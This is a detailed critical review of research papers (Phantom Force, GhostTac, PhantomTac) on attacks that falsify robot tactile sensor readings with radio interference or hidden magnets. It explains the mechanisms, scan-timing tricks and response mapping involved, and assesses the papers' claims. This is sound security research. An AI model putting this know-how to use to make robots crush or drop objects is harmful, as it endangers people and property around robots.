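In a trial with exactly the average values from the experiment, a true force of 1 newton straight down would read as 9.2 newtons, with a normal component of about 5.2 newtons and a shear component of about 7.6. The error in the normal component could make a gripper loosen its grip, while the error in the shear component could make it tighten.

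Individual readings varied widely around these averages, so "amplified ninefold" does not describe a typical reading very well. The standard deviation of the amplitude ratio, 8.9, is almost as large as the mean of 9.2, and the ratio can't be negative. If half the readings were 18.1 times the true force and the other half only 0.3 times, the mean and standard deviation would be the same. Likewise, an even split between readings that pointed the right way and readings about 83 degrees off would fit the figures for direction. The real data were surely less tidy than these examples.

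Part of the variation may come from expressing the error as a ratio. If interference adds a false force, as it adds a false voltage in *Ghost Talk*, the ratio depends on the weight being measured. An extra 4 newtons straight down would make a 50 g weight read as about nine times its true weight, but a 500 g weight as less than twice. The false force in newtons would be more useful for predicting what a gripper would do, because it shifts the controller's target. Kong and colleagues report neither this force nor the weights they used.

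The abstract also says that the attack turned the direction of the force by 65 degrees. That does not match the table, because an angle with a cosine of 0.56 is about 56 degrees. Averaging can't account for the difference, because the mean angle can be at most about 57 degrees when the mean cosine is 0.56. Reaching that maximum would require about 92% of readings to be 46 degrees off and the rest to point exactly backwards. The 65 degrees could be a median or the result of a single trial, but the paper doesn't explain it.

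### Why the classifier failed

For a given weight, such as 200 g, the random forest's precision is the share of windows it labelled "200 g" that came from that weight. Its recall is the share of windows from that weight that it labelled "200 g". Under attack, both fell from 0.95 to zero, so the forest never labelled a window correctly.

Random guesses are occasionally right, so a score of exactly zero suggests a systematic shift in the readings. Kong and colleagues attribute the score to the large change in amplitude, which moved the data entirely outside the range the forest had learned. Decision trees handle such data badly because a tree whose highest threshold is 5, for example, treats values of 6 and 60 alike.

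This probably isn't the full explanation. If the interference had only made every weight seem heavier, the forest would have tended to label them all as the heaviest one, and it would have been right about that one. The false shear may also have misled it, or the attack trials may have left out the heaviest weight. The paper doesn't report how many trials were run, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

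Kong and colleagues call the interference an adversarial perturbation and describe the waves as "carefully crafted". They chose the frequency carefully for its effect on the sensor, but they did not tailor the tone to the classifier or design it to turn one particular answer into another. Multiplying the clean readings by nine in software would probably have made the forest fail just as badly. The attack therefore has more in common with blinding a camera with a laser than with the gradient sign method. The result leaves open whether a tactile classifier would also fail under a small false force within its normal range.

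### The crushing scenario

According to the abstract, an attacker could make a robot hand crush fragile objects or drop dangerous ones. The hardware test lends some support to the risk of dropping, since the readings were too high on average. But no gripper acted on the false readings in that test.

Kong and colleagues used a simulated robot arm with a magnetic tactile sensor to study how an attack could make a robot crush an object. In the simulation, the gripper holds an object steadily with about 35 newtons when the attack makes the sensor reading drop to almost zero. They call this a "Phantom Release" because the data now indicate that the object is slipping out of the robot's grip. A closed-loop controller would typically respond by squeezing harder.

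The simulation does not include that response. The true force stays at about 35 newtons after the reading collapses, so the crushing is a prediction about what a controller would do next. The collapse is also an assumption, because the hardware results include no reading that fell to zero. The readings varied so much that some may well have been too low, but the average was far too high.

To bring a reading of 35 newtons down to zero, the interference would have to add a false force of about minus 35 newtons along the right axis. A steady grip is easier to cancel than a voice, because the false force can stay constant, while a signal that cancels a voice has to keep changing. An attacker doesn't need to bring the reading to zero, though. A false force of minus 10 newtons would make a controller that had been holding the object at 35 newtons tighten its grip to about 45.

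The prediction is reasonable, since lowered readings made a real gripper damage a carton in the magnet experiments by Zhang and colleagues. But 35 newtons is a slightly odd choice for a scenario about fragile objects. Anything that survives a steady grip of 35 newtons is fairly sturdy, and about 9 newtons permanently crushed the paper cups in the rice-pouring experiment.

The attack's range of less than 1 cm is also a serious practical limit. The touchscreen attacks worked at three or four times that distance, on a device that lay still on a table. A robot's fingertip moves, and a transmitter that close would almost have to be part of the object or of the surface where the hand comes to rest. Kong and colleagues leave the range and power requirements to future work, along with whether capacitive, piezoresistive and optical sensors are vulnerable too.

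## GhostTac: false pressure patterns made with radio signals

Kong and colleagues left open how far away a radio attack on touch could work, and whether it would affect sensors without magnets. Wang and colleagues partly answered both questions in *GhostTac*, first posted in August 2026. They attacked 15 commercial sensors, 14 of them piezoresistive and one capacitive, and in one test they attacked a robot hand from 3 metres away and made it squeeze a bottle. They also had much closer control over the false readings: they could choose whether a sensor read too high or too low, by roughly how much and on which part of the array, and they could make the false pressure move.

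### From a radio wave to a steady force

The radio waves in this attack reverse direction around a billion times a second, while a tactile array refreshes its readings perhaps a few hundred times a second. If the interference only added to the sensor's signal, it would average out to zero. It produces a steady false force reading because the wiring picks up the radio waves and the transistors distort them, creating a slow component that the amplifier boosts while filtering out the fast one.

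According to Wang and colleagues, a wire works as an antenna when its length is between a fiftieth and a half of the signal's wavelength. At 1 GHz the wavelength is 30 cm, so any wire from 6 mm to 15 cm long can pick up the signal, which probably includes much of the wiring in a robot hand. Within that range, the pick-up varies sharply with frequency because it depends on the shape of the wire and the circuit around it. These details are hard to know from outside, so the researchers tried one frequency after another and watched the readings. Different frequencies affect different sensors in the hand most, so an attacker can disturb one sensor and largely spare its neighbours, or combine frequencies to disturb several at once.

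The distortion happens inside the amplifier. The microphone attacks in *Ghost Talk* relied on a small squared term in the amplifier's response, and Analog Devices' *RFI Rectification Concepts* (2009), a chip maker's tutorial for circuit designers, explains where such a term comes from. In a bipolar transistor, one of the two common types, the current grows exponentially with the input voltage. If the resting current is $I_C$, a small extra voltage $v$ changes it to

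$$I = I_C\,e^{v/V_T} \approx I_C\left(1 + \frac{v}{V_T} + \frac{v^2}{2V_T^2}\right),$$

where $V_T$ is a constant, about 25.7 millivolts at room temperature. Now let $v$ be the interference, $V_x\cos(\omega t)$. The middle term swings equally far up and down, so it averages to zero. The last term cannot do that, because a square is never negative. Since $\cos^2(\omega t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\cos 2\omega t)$, it splits into two parts:

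$$\frac{I_C}{2}\left(\frac{V_x}{V_T}\right)^2\cos^2(\omega t) = \frac{I_C}{4}\left(\frac{V_x}{V_T}\right)^2 + \frac{I_C}{4}\left(\frac{V_x}{V_T}\right)^2\cos(2\omega t).$$

The first part on the right is a steady current proportional to the square of the interference's amplitude. Engineers call this conversion of an alternating signal into a steady one rectification.

In the tutorial's example, 10 millivolts of interference shift a transistor's resting current of 1 milliamp by about 38 microamps, or 4%. A genuine steady input of about 1 millivolt would have the same effect. Halving the interference to 5 millivolts cuts the shift to a quarter.

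The amplifiers in tactile sensors are too slow to follow signals at one or two billion cycles a second, so both fast parts shrink to almost nothing. But they amplify the steady part as much as they would a real change in pressure. Noise filters later in the circuit don't remove this false signal, because it is now as slow as the signal from a finger pressing on the pad. Wang and colleagues tested this by sending interference through a wire into a single amplifier chip. The output shifted by a steady amount, and the remaining alternating signal was too weak to distinguish from the noise.

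The formula only allows a positive shift, but in the chip test one frequency raised the output and another lowered it. A likely reason is that this kind of amplifier subtracts one input from the other, so rectification at the first input raises the output and rectification at the second lowers it. The frequency determines which input picks up more interference. An attacker can therefore use the same transmitter to make a gripper drop an object or crush it.

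Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues had already used rectification to falsify temperature readings in *Trick or Heat?* (2019), and found that the signal's frequency determines whether the reading is too high or too low. From 1.9 metres away, they made an infant incubator heat its cabin to 38.5 °C, and from 1 metre they made it cool the cabin to 29 °C, without setting off the temperature alarms. The incubator adjusted its temperature in response to false readings, just as a gripper with closed-loop control would adjust its grip.

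Amplifiers that run on very little current tend to be the most vulnerable, according to Analog Devices. Field-effect transistors, a common type of transistor, are much less sensitive, by a factor of about 1,500 in one comparison at equal current. The chip that Wang and colleagues tested is common in tactile sensors partly because it uses little power. In *SoK*, a survey of more than 80 studies of deliberate electromagnetic interference and defences against it, Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026) warn that energy-efficient electronics in general have less margin against false signals because they use lower voltages.

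### Controlling the strength

The power of a radio signal is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so the false force should be proportional to the power that reaches the sensor. In a test on a robot hand, the false weight grew roughly in proportion to the transmitted power, until the interference became so strong that the sensor stopped working. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the attacker's distance cuts the false force to about a quarter.

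To make the false force vary over time, Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the radio wave, as in the microphone attacks. If the wave has a typical amplitude $A$ and the attacker adds a variation $m(t)$, the steady shift is proportional to

$$(A+m)^2 = A^2 + 2Am + m^2.$$

When $m$ is small compared with $A$, the last term contributes little, and the change in the false force is nearly proportional to $m$. For example, raising the amplitude by 10% increases the shift by 21%, of which 20 percentage points come from the middle term. The researchers tried smooth waves, ramps and pulses, and the sensor's output closely followed all three. A robot would register a ramp as gradual compression and a wave as vibration.

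### How timing places the false pressure

An attacker can control where the false pressure appears because a piezoresistive array is scanned line by line. Here, "driven lines" are the lines that receive the voltage, and "reading lines" are the ones that cross them. The software attributes any signal it receives to the driven line that is live at that moment.

In an array with eight driven lines, each live for half a millisecond, a full scan takes 4 milliseconds. Continuous interference adds false pressure everywhere. If the interference is on only during the third half-millisecond of each scan, the false pressure appears only on the third line, even though the radio wave reaches the whole array. Starting the pulse later shifts the false pressure to a later line, and a pulse of a full millisecond covers two lines. When Wang and colleagues lengthened their pulses from 6% to 60% of the cycle,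 the affected area steadily widened.

The false pressure moves when the pulses are slightly out of step with the sensor's scans. Pulses that repeat every 4 milliseconds hit the same line in every scan. If they repeat every 4.01 milliseconds, each one arrives a hundredth of a millisecond later in the scan than the one before. After 50 scans, or about a fifth of a second, the false pressure has moved by one line, and it crosses the whole array in 1.6 seconds. Pulses that come slightly too early make it move the other way. The same effect makes wagon wheels in films seem to turn slowly forwards or backwards. In the experiment, the researchers could set the speed and direction by changing the rate of a few hundred pulses per second by less than one.

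To put the false pressure on a chosen line, the attacker also has to know when each scan begins. Wang and colleagues timed their pulses using the faint radio signal that the array emits whenever a driven line switches on. Without these emissions, an attacker can still control the false pressure's width and movement, and can hold it in one place, but can't choose the place. Jiang and colleagues note that such emissions are weak, so an attacker often has to be close to the device to pick them up. Someone several metres away might therefore be able to add a false force but not choose where it appears.

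Timing controls the position of the false pressure along only one axis. The radio wave reaches all the reading lines at once, so every taxel on the live line gets some false pressure, creating a stripe across the array. An attacker generally can't fake a single fingertip in one corner, though Wang and colleagues mention an exception for arrays whose reading lines respond to different frequencies. A stripe looks unlike most real contacts, which helps in detecting the attack.

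The touchscreen attack *GhostTouch*, on which some of the same researchers had worked, controlled both coordinates of a false touch. Phone screens scan their lines in the same way, and Wang, Mitev and colleagues set one coordinate by timing their pulses to match. The antenna's position set the other, because the antenna was at most 4 cm from the screen and mainly disturbed the nearest part of the grid. In a first experiment with untimed pulses, the false touches on six phones clustered along a line, which was vertical on three phones and horizontal on the other three, apparently depending on which way the screen's reading lines ran. A transmitter farther away covers all the reading lines, so it is easier to aim but can't control the coordinate that the antenna's position set in *GhostTouch*.

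### Tests on fifteen sensors

Wang and colleagues tested ten separate sensor modules and five sensors built into two robot hands, from eight manufacturers in all. Every sensor gave readings that were too high at some frequencies and too low at others. The researchers also tried to disable each sensor and succeeded with 13 of the 15. The table shows eight of the sensors. The false readings are averages per taxel, in grams, and the last column gives the number of successful attempts to disable the sensor.

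| Sensor | Taxels | Raised reading | Lowered reading | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 pad | 36 | +4,812 g | −374 g | 10 of 10 |
| 4 by 8 pad | 32 | +303 g | −60 g | 10 of 10 |
| 16 by 16 pad | 256 | +5 g | −342 g | 10 of 10 |
| 12 by 8 pad | 96 | +130 g | −3 g | 6 of 10 |
| Single-taxel sensor | 1 | +811 g | −277 g | 10 of 10 |
| Capacitive fingertip | 3 | +223 g | −132 g | 7 of 10 |
| Robot palm | 112 | +2,130 g | −1,859 g | 10 of 10 |
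| Fingertip of a second hand | 72 | +483 g | −99 g | Never |

The 6 by 6 pad reported an average false weight of 4,812 g on each of its 36 taxels. Together that makes

$$36 \times 4{,}812\ \text{g} = 173{,}232\ \text{g},$$

or about 173 kg, roughly the weight of two adults. The highest single reading was 4,870 g, only about 1% above the average. With readings so even, it is possible that every taxel had reached the top of its range, in which case the total depends more on the sensor's design than on the strength of the attack. A module called "Sole", presumably for feet, gave an even stranger result. Its 24 taxels averaged about 127 kg each, which adds up to 3 tonnes.

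Software could easily reject false readings this large. Smaller errors would be harder to detect and could still cause damage. For a plastic bottle, Wang and colleagues calculated that the hand would let go if the readings were more than 7 g too high per taxel on average, or 784 g in total over the palm's 112 taxels. It would visibly squeeze the bottle if they were more than 20 g too low per taxel, or 2,240 g in total. The false readings in the table are about 300 and 90 times these thresholds, respectively, so an attacker at close range could use a much weaker signal and still succeed.

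All 15 sensors were vulnerable in both directions, but by a lenient standard that counted any shift larger than the measurement noise. The 16 by 16 pad read only 5 g too high per taxel, and the 12 by 8 pad only 3 g too low, although the researchers gave that pad and the second hand's fingertip ten times as much signal power as the others. Small errors can still add up over an array. Three grams on each of 96 taxels is 288 g, or about 2.8 newtons, and a grip of 2 newtons was enough to deform an empty cup in the rice-pouring experiment. The evidence for piezoresistive sensors is broad, but a single capacitive fingertip is weak evidence about capacitive sensors in general.

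Attempts to disable sensors had more consistent results. On the 13 sensors that the attack disabled at least once, 120 of 130 attempts succeeded. The researchers examined two of the disabled sensors more closely. In one module, the interference garbled the messages to the computer, and restarting the software fixed the problem. In a robot hand, the sensor's reading briefly jumped to 65,535 g and then fell to zero. The first number is the largest that 16 binary digits can represent, so it was probably an error value. The zero is more dangerous for anything in the robot's grip, and it persisted after the transmission stopped, until someone restarted the hardware.

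### Grasping

The first of three case studies used a robot arm with a five-fingered hand and a controller that kept the measured force between two limits. When the interference lowered the readings, the hand squeezed too hard and deformed a paper cup and a silicone model of a human hand. When the interference raised the readings, the hand dropped glass bottles and an intravenous infusion device. Wang and colleagues report clear effects in all ten trials for both kinds of attack.

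This is probably the most important result in *GhostTac*. *Phantom Force* predicted crushing from a simulation in which the gripper never reacted. In *GhostTac*, a real controller acted on false readings over many control cycles and damaged real objects.

The grasping attack also needed little precision. Jiang and colleagues distinguish disrupting attacks, which only make a system malfunction, from controlling attacks, which force it into a state the attacker chose and usually require knowledge of its internal timing. The grasping attack falls between the two. The attacker has to choose the direction of the error and make it large enough, but doesn't need to know when the array scans each line, because the interference can cover the whole sensor.

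### False slip and hidden slip

A robot can also use a tactile array to notice that an object is sliding. The method in the second case study tracks the centre of pressure, the average position of the contact weighted by how hard each taxel is pressed:

$$c = \frac{\sum_i p_i x_i}{\sum_i p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the pressure on taxel $i$ and $x_i$ is its position. If $c$ keeps moving in one direction, the software reports a slip. If $c$ stays put, it reports a secure grip. Without interference, the method correctly judged ten stable grasps and ten slides of a medical bottle.

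To fake a slip, the attacker moves a stripe of false pressure across the array while the object stays still. Suppose the object presses with 500 g in total and the stripe adds another 500 g. If the stripe moves 20 mm, the centre of pressure moves 10 mm. The attacker can match the stripe's width to the object and adjust the stripe's speed. A faster apparent slip triggers a stronger response from the robot, which could crush something fragile.

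Hiding a real slip is even simpler in principle. Suppose the 500 g object slides by 20 mm while the interference adds 4,500 g of false pressure that doesn't move. The object accounts for a tenth of the total pressure, so the measured centre of pressure moves only 2 mm. A detector that ignores shifts this small would report a stable grip until the object fell.

Wang and colleagues repeated each attack ten times and got consistent results. They don't report how the hand reacted to the wrong judgements, so the claims that it would crush or drop objects are again inferences, though the grasping trials make them more believable.

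A stripe can only travel from one driven line to the next, so the attacker can't fake a slip at right angles to that direction. But motionless false pressure dilutes the movement of the centre along both axes, so it could hide a slip in any direction. This wouldn't require a stripe or any timing, because constant interference over the whole array would have the same effect, as long as the software didn't reject the unusually high total.

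### Recognising materials

In the third case study, a sensor with nine taxels slid across a material at constant speed. An LSTM, a neural network designed for sequential data, classified the material as one of four. Its input was the nine pressure readings at each of 50 moments, or 450 numbers.

The attack on this network resembles the adversarial perturbations used against image recognition more closely than anything in *Phantom Force* does. Wang and colleagues first searched on a computer for the strength, position and width of false pressure that would most increase the network's error, then produced that pattern with radio signals. An attack on a camera can change thousands of pixels separately. This search adjusted only a few quantities, but the network still misidentified all four materials.

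However, the evidence is thin. The dataset contained 80 samples, with 64 for training and 16 for validation, or about four per material if the split was even. A network with so little training data may be easy to confuse. The researchers don't report how many times they tested the attack. They also don't compare the optimised pattern with random interference of the same strength, so it isn't clear whether the optimisation mattered or any strong interference would have worked as well. In the patch experiments by Liu and colleagues, a random patch caused a substantial share of the failures.

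### Range and practical limits

When the researchers used a compact antenna, the false weight on the palm sensor shrank steadily with distance, but at the highest power they could still disable the sensor from 40 cm away. Aim mattered little. At 10 cm, the antenna could point up to 60 degrees too high or too low and still shift the readings. Even when turned 90 degrees sideways, it caused an error of 310 g.

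The 3-metre test used a specialised high-gain antenna with a clear line of sight to the hand. The signal lowered the reading by 426 g on each taxel that touched the bottle. Six to ten taxels were in contact, so the total error was between 2.6 and 4.3 kg, compared with the 2.24 kg needed for a visible squeeze. If the false force falls with the square of the distance, the same equipment could visibly squeeze this bottle from a maximum of only 3.2 to 4.1 metres. Wang and colleagues also squeezed the bottle through a window, a wooden door and a wall, but they give no distances or success rates for those tests.

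Jiang and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to August 2025, found that most interference attacks had worked only at close range. Many researchers assumed that stronger amplifiers and better antennas would extend the distance, but few had tested this. *GhostTac* supports the assumption with a single measurement at 3 metres, for a crude attack that only has to lower the readings. It did not test false slips or pressure on a chosen line at that distance.

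Wang and colleagues imagine an attacker who walks past a hospital robot with a transmitter in a bag, or hides one under a table and switches it on remotely. The table scenario is more convincing because the robot's hand would repeatedly come close to the transmitter. An attacker walking past would be within range for only a few seconds, and the hand might be moving as well. The researchers found that the attack still works during a moving grasp as long as the sensor stays within the affected region. They expect it to weaken when the hand moves fast or turns away, and suggest that an attacker would then have to follow the hand with a camera and keep turning the antenna towards it.

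The attacker also needs to study an identical device beforehand to find the frequencies that work and the timing of the scan. Robot hands are commercial products, so anyone with enough money can buy one to study. The results may not transfer perfectly to a different robot with the same sensor, because the best frequency depends on the wiring and the surrounding circuit. In the incubator attack, Tu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could watch the temperature display or the heating lights and adjust the signal. A gripper may show no visible effect of the signal until it drops an object.

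### The claim to be first

Wang and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, *GhostTac* is the first contactless attack that manipulates tactile sensing through electromagnetic interference. Their conclusion repeats the claim without the qualification. The claim is wrong as worded, because Kong and colleagues presented *Phantom Force* at a conference in early June 2026, more than two months before *GhostTac* appeared. Their probe was less than 1 cm from the fingertip but didn't touch it, and the interference changed the measured force.

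*GhostTac* doesn't cite *Phantom Force*, even in the version of November 2026. This is a little surprising, because Youqian Zhang, a co-author of *Phantom Force*, wrote the *SoK* survey with three *GhostTac* co-authors. The omission may be an oversight, as the earlier paper is only three pages long.

A second claim is also somewhat overstated. Wang and colleagues say that previous work, including *Trick or Heat?*, left out rectification or discussed it only briefly. But in that paper, Tu and colleagues derived the steady term from the transistor's response, measured it by injecting signals directly into a circuit, and made it the basis of their attack. Likewise, the timing method comes largely from *GhostTouch*.

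*Phantom Force* showed that radio waves can disturb one magnetic fingertip, but the readings varied so much that an attacker could hardly have predicted the next one. *GhostTac* showed that an attacker can set the direction and approximate size of a false force on many commercial pressure arrays, move it along one axis, and make a working gripper fail.

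## PhantomTac: thin magnets hidden on objects

A radio attacker needs a transmitter near the robot during the attack. *PhantomTac*, a paper by Zhang and colleagues for a security conference in The Hague in November 2026, describes an attack without this requirement. The attacker sticks a few tiny permanent magnets to an object, hides them under a label such as a QR code, and leaves. When a magnetic tactile sensor later touches the label, it registers a false force. Unlike a printed patch, the magnets work in the dark, and they also work under a cover because paper, glue and plastic hardly affect a magnetic field.

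Researchers had already put magnets on objects to help robots. *Localization and Force Feedback with Passive Soft Magnets for Robotic Manipulation* (2020) describes soft magnetic stickers that a field detector in a robot's fingertip could locate to within a millimetre. The robot could then pick up each object by the same spot every time.

### How a sensor subtracts outside fields

A field detector under a soft fingertip measures the sum of several fields:

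$$B = B_{\text{magnet}} + B_{\text{Earth}} + B_{\text{other}}.$$

Only the first term, from the magnet inside the soft material, carries information about force, and a single detector cannot separate it from the rest. In *A Gradiometric Magnetic Force Sensor Immune to Stray Magnetic Fields*, Le Signor, Dupré and Close (2022), engineers at the chip maker Melexis, fitted a magnetic sensor to a commercial robot hand and had the hand hold a balloon gently. When the sensor worked as a plain field detector, an approaching magnet made the hand release the balloon or crush it, depending on which pole faced the sensor.

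Engineers knew about the basic effect four years before *PhantomTac*, but they treated it as interference to remove. Kong and colleagues had also attacked a magnetic fingertip by radio five months before *PhantomTac*. Zhang and colleagues add an attack that uses magnets small enough to hide and also works on a sensor that copes well with ordinary outside fields.

The remedy that Le Signor, Dupré and Close proposed relies on distance. The embedded magnet is only a few millimetres from the detectors, while most other sources are much farther away. They therefore used a chip package with four detectors about 2 mm apart. The Earth's field is practically the same at all four, but the embedded magnet's field differs sharply from one to the next. In a follow-up, Le Signor, Dupré and colleagues (2023), in *Mass-Manufacturable 3D Magnetic Force Sensor for Robotic Grasping and Slip Detection*, describe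 the calculation. The software subtracts the average of the four readings from each one:

$$B_i' = B_i - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} B_j.$$

If an outside source adds the same amount to every detector's reading, it adds that amount to the average too, so subtracting the average from each reading removes it. The differences between the detectors remain, and a fitted model converts them into forces.

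Subtraction cut the error from 20% of the sensor's range to 0.3% in a uniform field about 40 times as strong as the Earth's. The robot hand also kept hold of the balloon when the magnet was only a few centimetres away. *OSMO* (2025) describes a tactile glove for teaching robots by demonstration that uses the same principle, combining two detectors per taxel with metal shielding. Hoogerwerf, Gasparin and colleagues (2025), in *Design of an Integrated MEMS Magnetic Gradiometer Rejecting Vibrations and Stray Fields*, call subtraction the traditional approach but point out that each detector still has to measure the outside field before the software can remove it, so it needs a wider range than the touch signal alone would require.

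### Why a small magnet gets through

The title of the 2022 paper calls the sensor "immune" to stray fields, but the follow-up states a condition: the outside source must be much farther away than the 2 mm between detectors. The inverse-cube law explains why. Suppose two detectors lie 2 mm apart, in line with an outside magnet. If the magnet is 100 mm from the nearer detector, it is 102 mm from the other, where its field is weaker by a factor of

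$$\left(\frac{100}{102}\right)^3 \approx 0.94.$$

The two readings differ by about 6%, so subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the outside field. If the magnet is 3 mm from the nearer detector, the factor is

$$\left(\frac{3}{5}\right)^3 \approx 0.22.$$

Now the readings differ by about 78%. Most of the outside field remains after the subtraction, and the software treats it as movement of the embedded magnet.

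In a real fingertip, the detectors lie side by side, and a magnet on the object is usually above them. If the magnet is 3 mm above one detector, it is about 3.6 mm from the next, and the field is about 42% weaker there. At 100 mm, the difference is less than 0.1%. The exact figures depend on the geometry, but a close magnet produces a large difference between detectors.

In the in-line example, a magnet 100 mm away would have to be about 500,000 times as strong as the one 3 mm away to produce the same difference. If the two were made of the same material and the near one had a volume of a few cubic millimetres, the far one would need a volume of roughly a couple of litres. This is why a hidden magnet can be tiny and a magnetic attack from across the room is impractical.

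### Four sensors from two makers

Zhang and colleagues compared a small magnet with a smart band, Bluetooth earbuds and a speaker. They placed each about 10 mm from a palm sensor made by PaXini and from a sensor made by XELA, another large manufacturer. Although the earbuds produced a stronger field than the magnet, none of the electronics had a lasting effect on the PaXini sensor. The magnet caused a steady false reading of 1.53 newtons on that sensor with nothing touching it. On the XELA sensor, the false readings from the electronics persisted and were 5.8 to 7.7 times as large as on the PaXini sensor.

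Two other PaXini models, a fingertip and a finger pad, did not respond to the electronics but registered 1.31 and 1.05 newtons next to the magnet. All four models were therefore vulnerable to a plain magnet not tailored to them. However, this test did not involve a robot. Zhang and colleagues also say that an attacker who wants a particular false force has to study each model and design a tag for it.

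The paper attributes the contrast between the magnet and the electronics to subtraction, but that is probably only part of the explanation. By the in-line calculation, the field from a source 10 mm away still differs by 42% between detectors 2 mm apart, and the field from a source 20 mm away by 25%. Earbuds that close should leave a clear signal even after subtraction. The PaXini sensors may also correct their readings in some other way, and the paper does not establish how they reject outside fields. The Melexis design, whose subtraction is well documented, was not among the four tested. XELA's sensors grew out of research designs with a single detector per taxel, which may be why the electronics affected the one in the test so strongly.

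Sensor designers have measured similar errors without an attacker in mind. *Magnetic Tactile-Driven Soft Actuator for Intelligent Grasping and Firmness Evaluation* (2025) reports that an object covered in ferrite, a material that distorts nearby magnetic fields, disturbed the sensor. The paper recommends staying at least 7.5 mm from such objects, which is difficult for a gripper because it has to touch what it grasps. Pattabiraman, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *eFlesh*, had better results with phones, scissors and other household objects. The object with the largest effect changed their sensor's signal less than pressing the sensor's surface in by 1 mm would.

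Interference is much easier to remove when the position of its source is known. In *Deformable In-Hand Slip-Aware Tactile Sensor with Integrated Velocity Sensing* (2026), two magnetic sensors on opposite fingers disturbed each other's readings by up to 1.6 newtons. Software could predict this disturbance from the known distance between the fingers and reduce it to at most 0.13 newtons. The robot has no such position information for a magnet hidden under a label, so software can't predict its interference in the same way.

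*Bio-Skin-Palm* (Guo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct for unknown magnets. A magnet 1 cm from the robot palm raised the typical force error from 0.23 to 1.29 newtons. The palm also has a pressure-sensitive layer that magnets do not affect. When this layer detects no contact but the magnetic detectors measure a force, the software treats that force as interference and learns to subtract it. Once contact begins, the software keeps the correction fixed. This reduced the error to 0.32 newtons for a magnet in a fixed position.

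A tag on the object is harder to correct for because it moves closer to the detectors as the hand squeezes and thins the soft material. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their correction can't follow interference that changes during contact.

### Mapping a sensor's response

To make a sensor report a chosen force, rather than just disturb it, an attacker needs to predict the false force a magnet will produce. Zhang and colleagues did this by mapping the response of the PaXini palm sensor. They moved a tiny magnet through 441 positions just above the surface and recorded the three components of the reported force at each one. They repeated this with a second magnet, for 882 measurements in total. The method treats the sensor as a black box, so they didn't need to know how its software calculates force.

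To estimate the force between the measured positions, they used an interpolation model:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi\left(\|x-x_i\|\right), \qquad \phi(r) = r^2 \ln r.$$

$x$ is any position of the magnet, and $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the measured positions. Each weight $w_i$ has three components, one for each force axis. Fitting sets the weights so that the model reproduces the measurements and varies smoothly between them.

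Zhang and colleagues tested the model 1,000 times, each time leaving out a random 3% of the measurements and predicting them from the rest. The average error was below 0.09 newtons. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was about 0.16 newtons, so some predictions were considerably worse than the average. Both figures are small compared with the false forces the researchers wanted to produce.

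The map showed that a magnet mainly creates a false normal force above one spot on the sensor and a false shear force above another. The researchers looked for places where the component they wanted was strong and the other two were weak. With a single magnet, they produced a false normal force of about 4.2 newtons, with no more than 0.7 newtons along either shear axis. Turning a magnet over reverses the false force, so an attacker can raise or lower the reading. Zhang and colleagues informed the affected manufacturers and published their mapping code, but withheld the complete tag designs.

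The map provides less direct evidence for lowered readings. Zhang and colleagues give a range for normal force that starts at zero, so an untouched sensor would presumably still read zero near a magnet that lowers readings. Their example of a reversed force is a shear force, which can be negative. The size of a reduction in normal force can be seen only when something presses on the sensor, as in the robot trials.

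The attack also depends on the victim's sensor behaving like the attacker's copy, and Zhang and colleagues do not report using a map from one unit to attack another. Le Signor and colleagues found that hand-assembled magnetic sensors varied so much that each one needed its own calibration. When they moulded the soft parts industrially, they could calibrate one sensor and use the result for others from the same batch, with typical errors of about 0.3 newtons in the normal force. More consistent production reduces the calibration work, but it probably also makes an attacker's map more reliable.

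### The carton and the vase

Zhang and colleagues hid the tags under a printed QR code and tested them on two robots. The first was the robot arm that moved a small carton and had a force band of 1.3 to 2 newtons.

The second robot was a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, with the sensor on the back of its hand. It slowly extended its arm towards a vase and had to detect contact before knocking the vase over. The robot registered a contact after five readings in a row between 1.5 and 2 newtons, then stopped and withdrew its arm. Without a tag, both robots succeeded in all 20 trials. The table gives approximate times from the start of each movement.

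| Robot and tag | First force reading | Band reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, no tag | 5 s | 6.5 s | Carried the carton |
| Arm, raised reading | 4.1 s | 4.5 s | Dropped the carton |
| Arm, lowered reading | 4 s | 9 s | Crushed the carton |
| Humanoid, no tag | 2.5 s | 2.7 s | Touched the vase and withdrew |
| Humanoid, raised reading | 2.1 s | 2.3 s | Withdrew before touching the vase |
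| Humanoid, lowered reading | 2 s | Not before the vase fell | Knocked the vase over at 4.7 s |

With a raised reading, the arm reached its force band 2 seconds early, classified the grasp as stable, and started moving with a grip too weak to hold the carton. Going by the timing of the normal run, the fingers should not have touched the carton yet. But the carton fell during transport, so the fingers must have had some hold on it, and the timing of the two runs may not match exactly.

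When the tag lowered the force reading, the gripper kept closing for about 2.5 seconds longer than normal and crushed the carton. In the lowered runs of both robots, the sensor also began to report a force before contact would normally have occurred, which a field that only lowered the reading would not cause. The paper doesn't explain this early reading, but the tag may have raised the reading from farther away, because the direction of the false force varies with position.

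The false force in these runs also changed during the grasp, unlike the constant error of 1 newton in the simple force-band calculation. If squeezing brings a magnet from 3 mm to 2.5 mm from a detector, its field there grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{3}{2.5}\right)^3 \approx 1.73.$$

When the tag lowers the reading, squeezing harder also increases the false force that the gripper has to overcome. A tag that raises the reading doesn't need to produce a precise false force, because a stronger tag just makes the gripper stop earlier.

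If the tag lowered the reading by the full 4.2 newtons measured in the mapping experiment, the gripper would settle at a true force of 5.5 to 6.2 newtons, three to four times the intended force. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the true force with a separate gauge, so the carton's condition is the only evidence of how hard the gripper squeezed.

The vase trials show that the effect of a false reading depends on the task. When the reading was raised, the arm dropped a carton, while the humanoid left its task unfinished and the vase intact. A lowered reading caused damage in both cases because the robots waited for a force that registered too late or not at all.

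According to the abstract, false normal forces can crush an object and false shear forces can make a robot drop it. But in the experiments, false normal forces caused both the crushing and the dropping, and no robot trial used shear. The experiments therefore don't show how a tag would affect a controller that relies on shear, like the one in the paper-cup hand.

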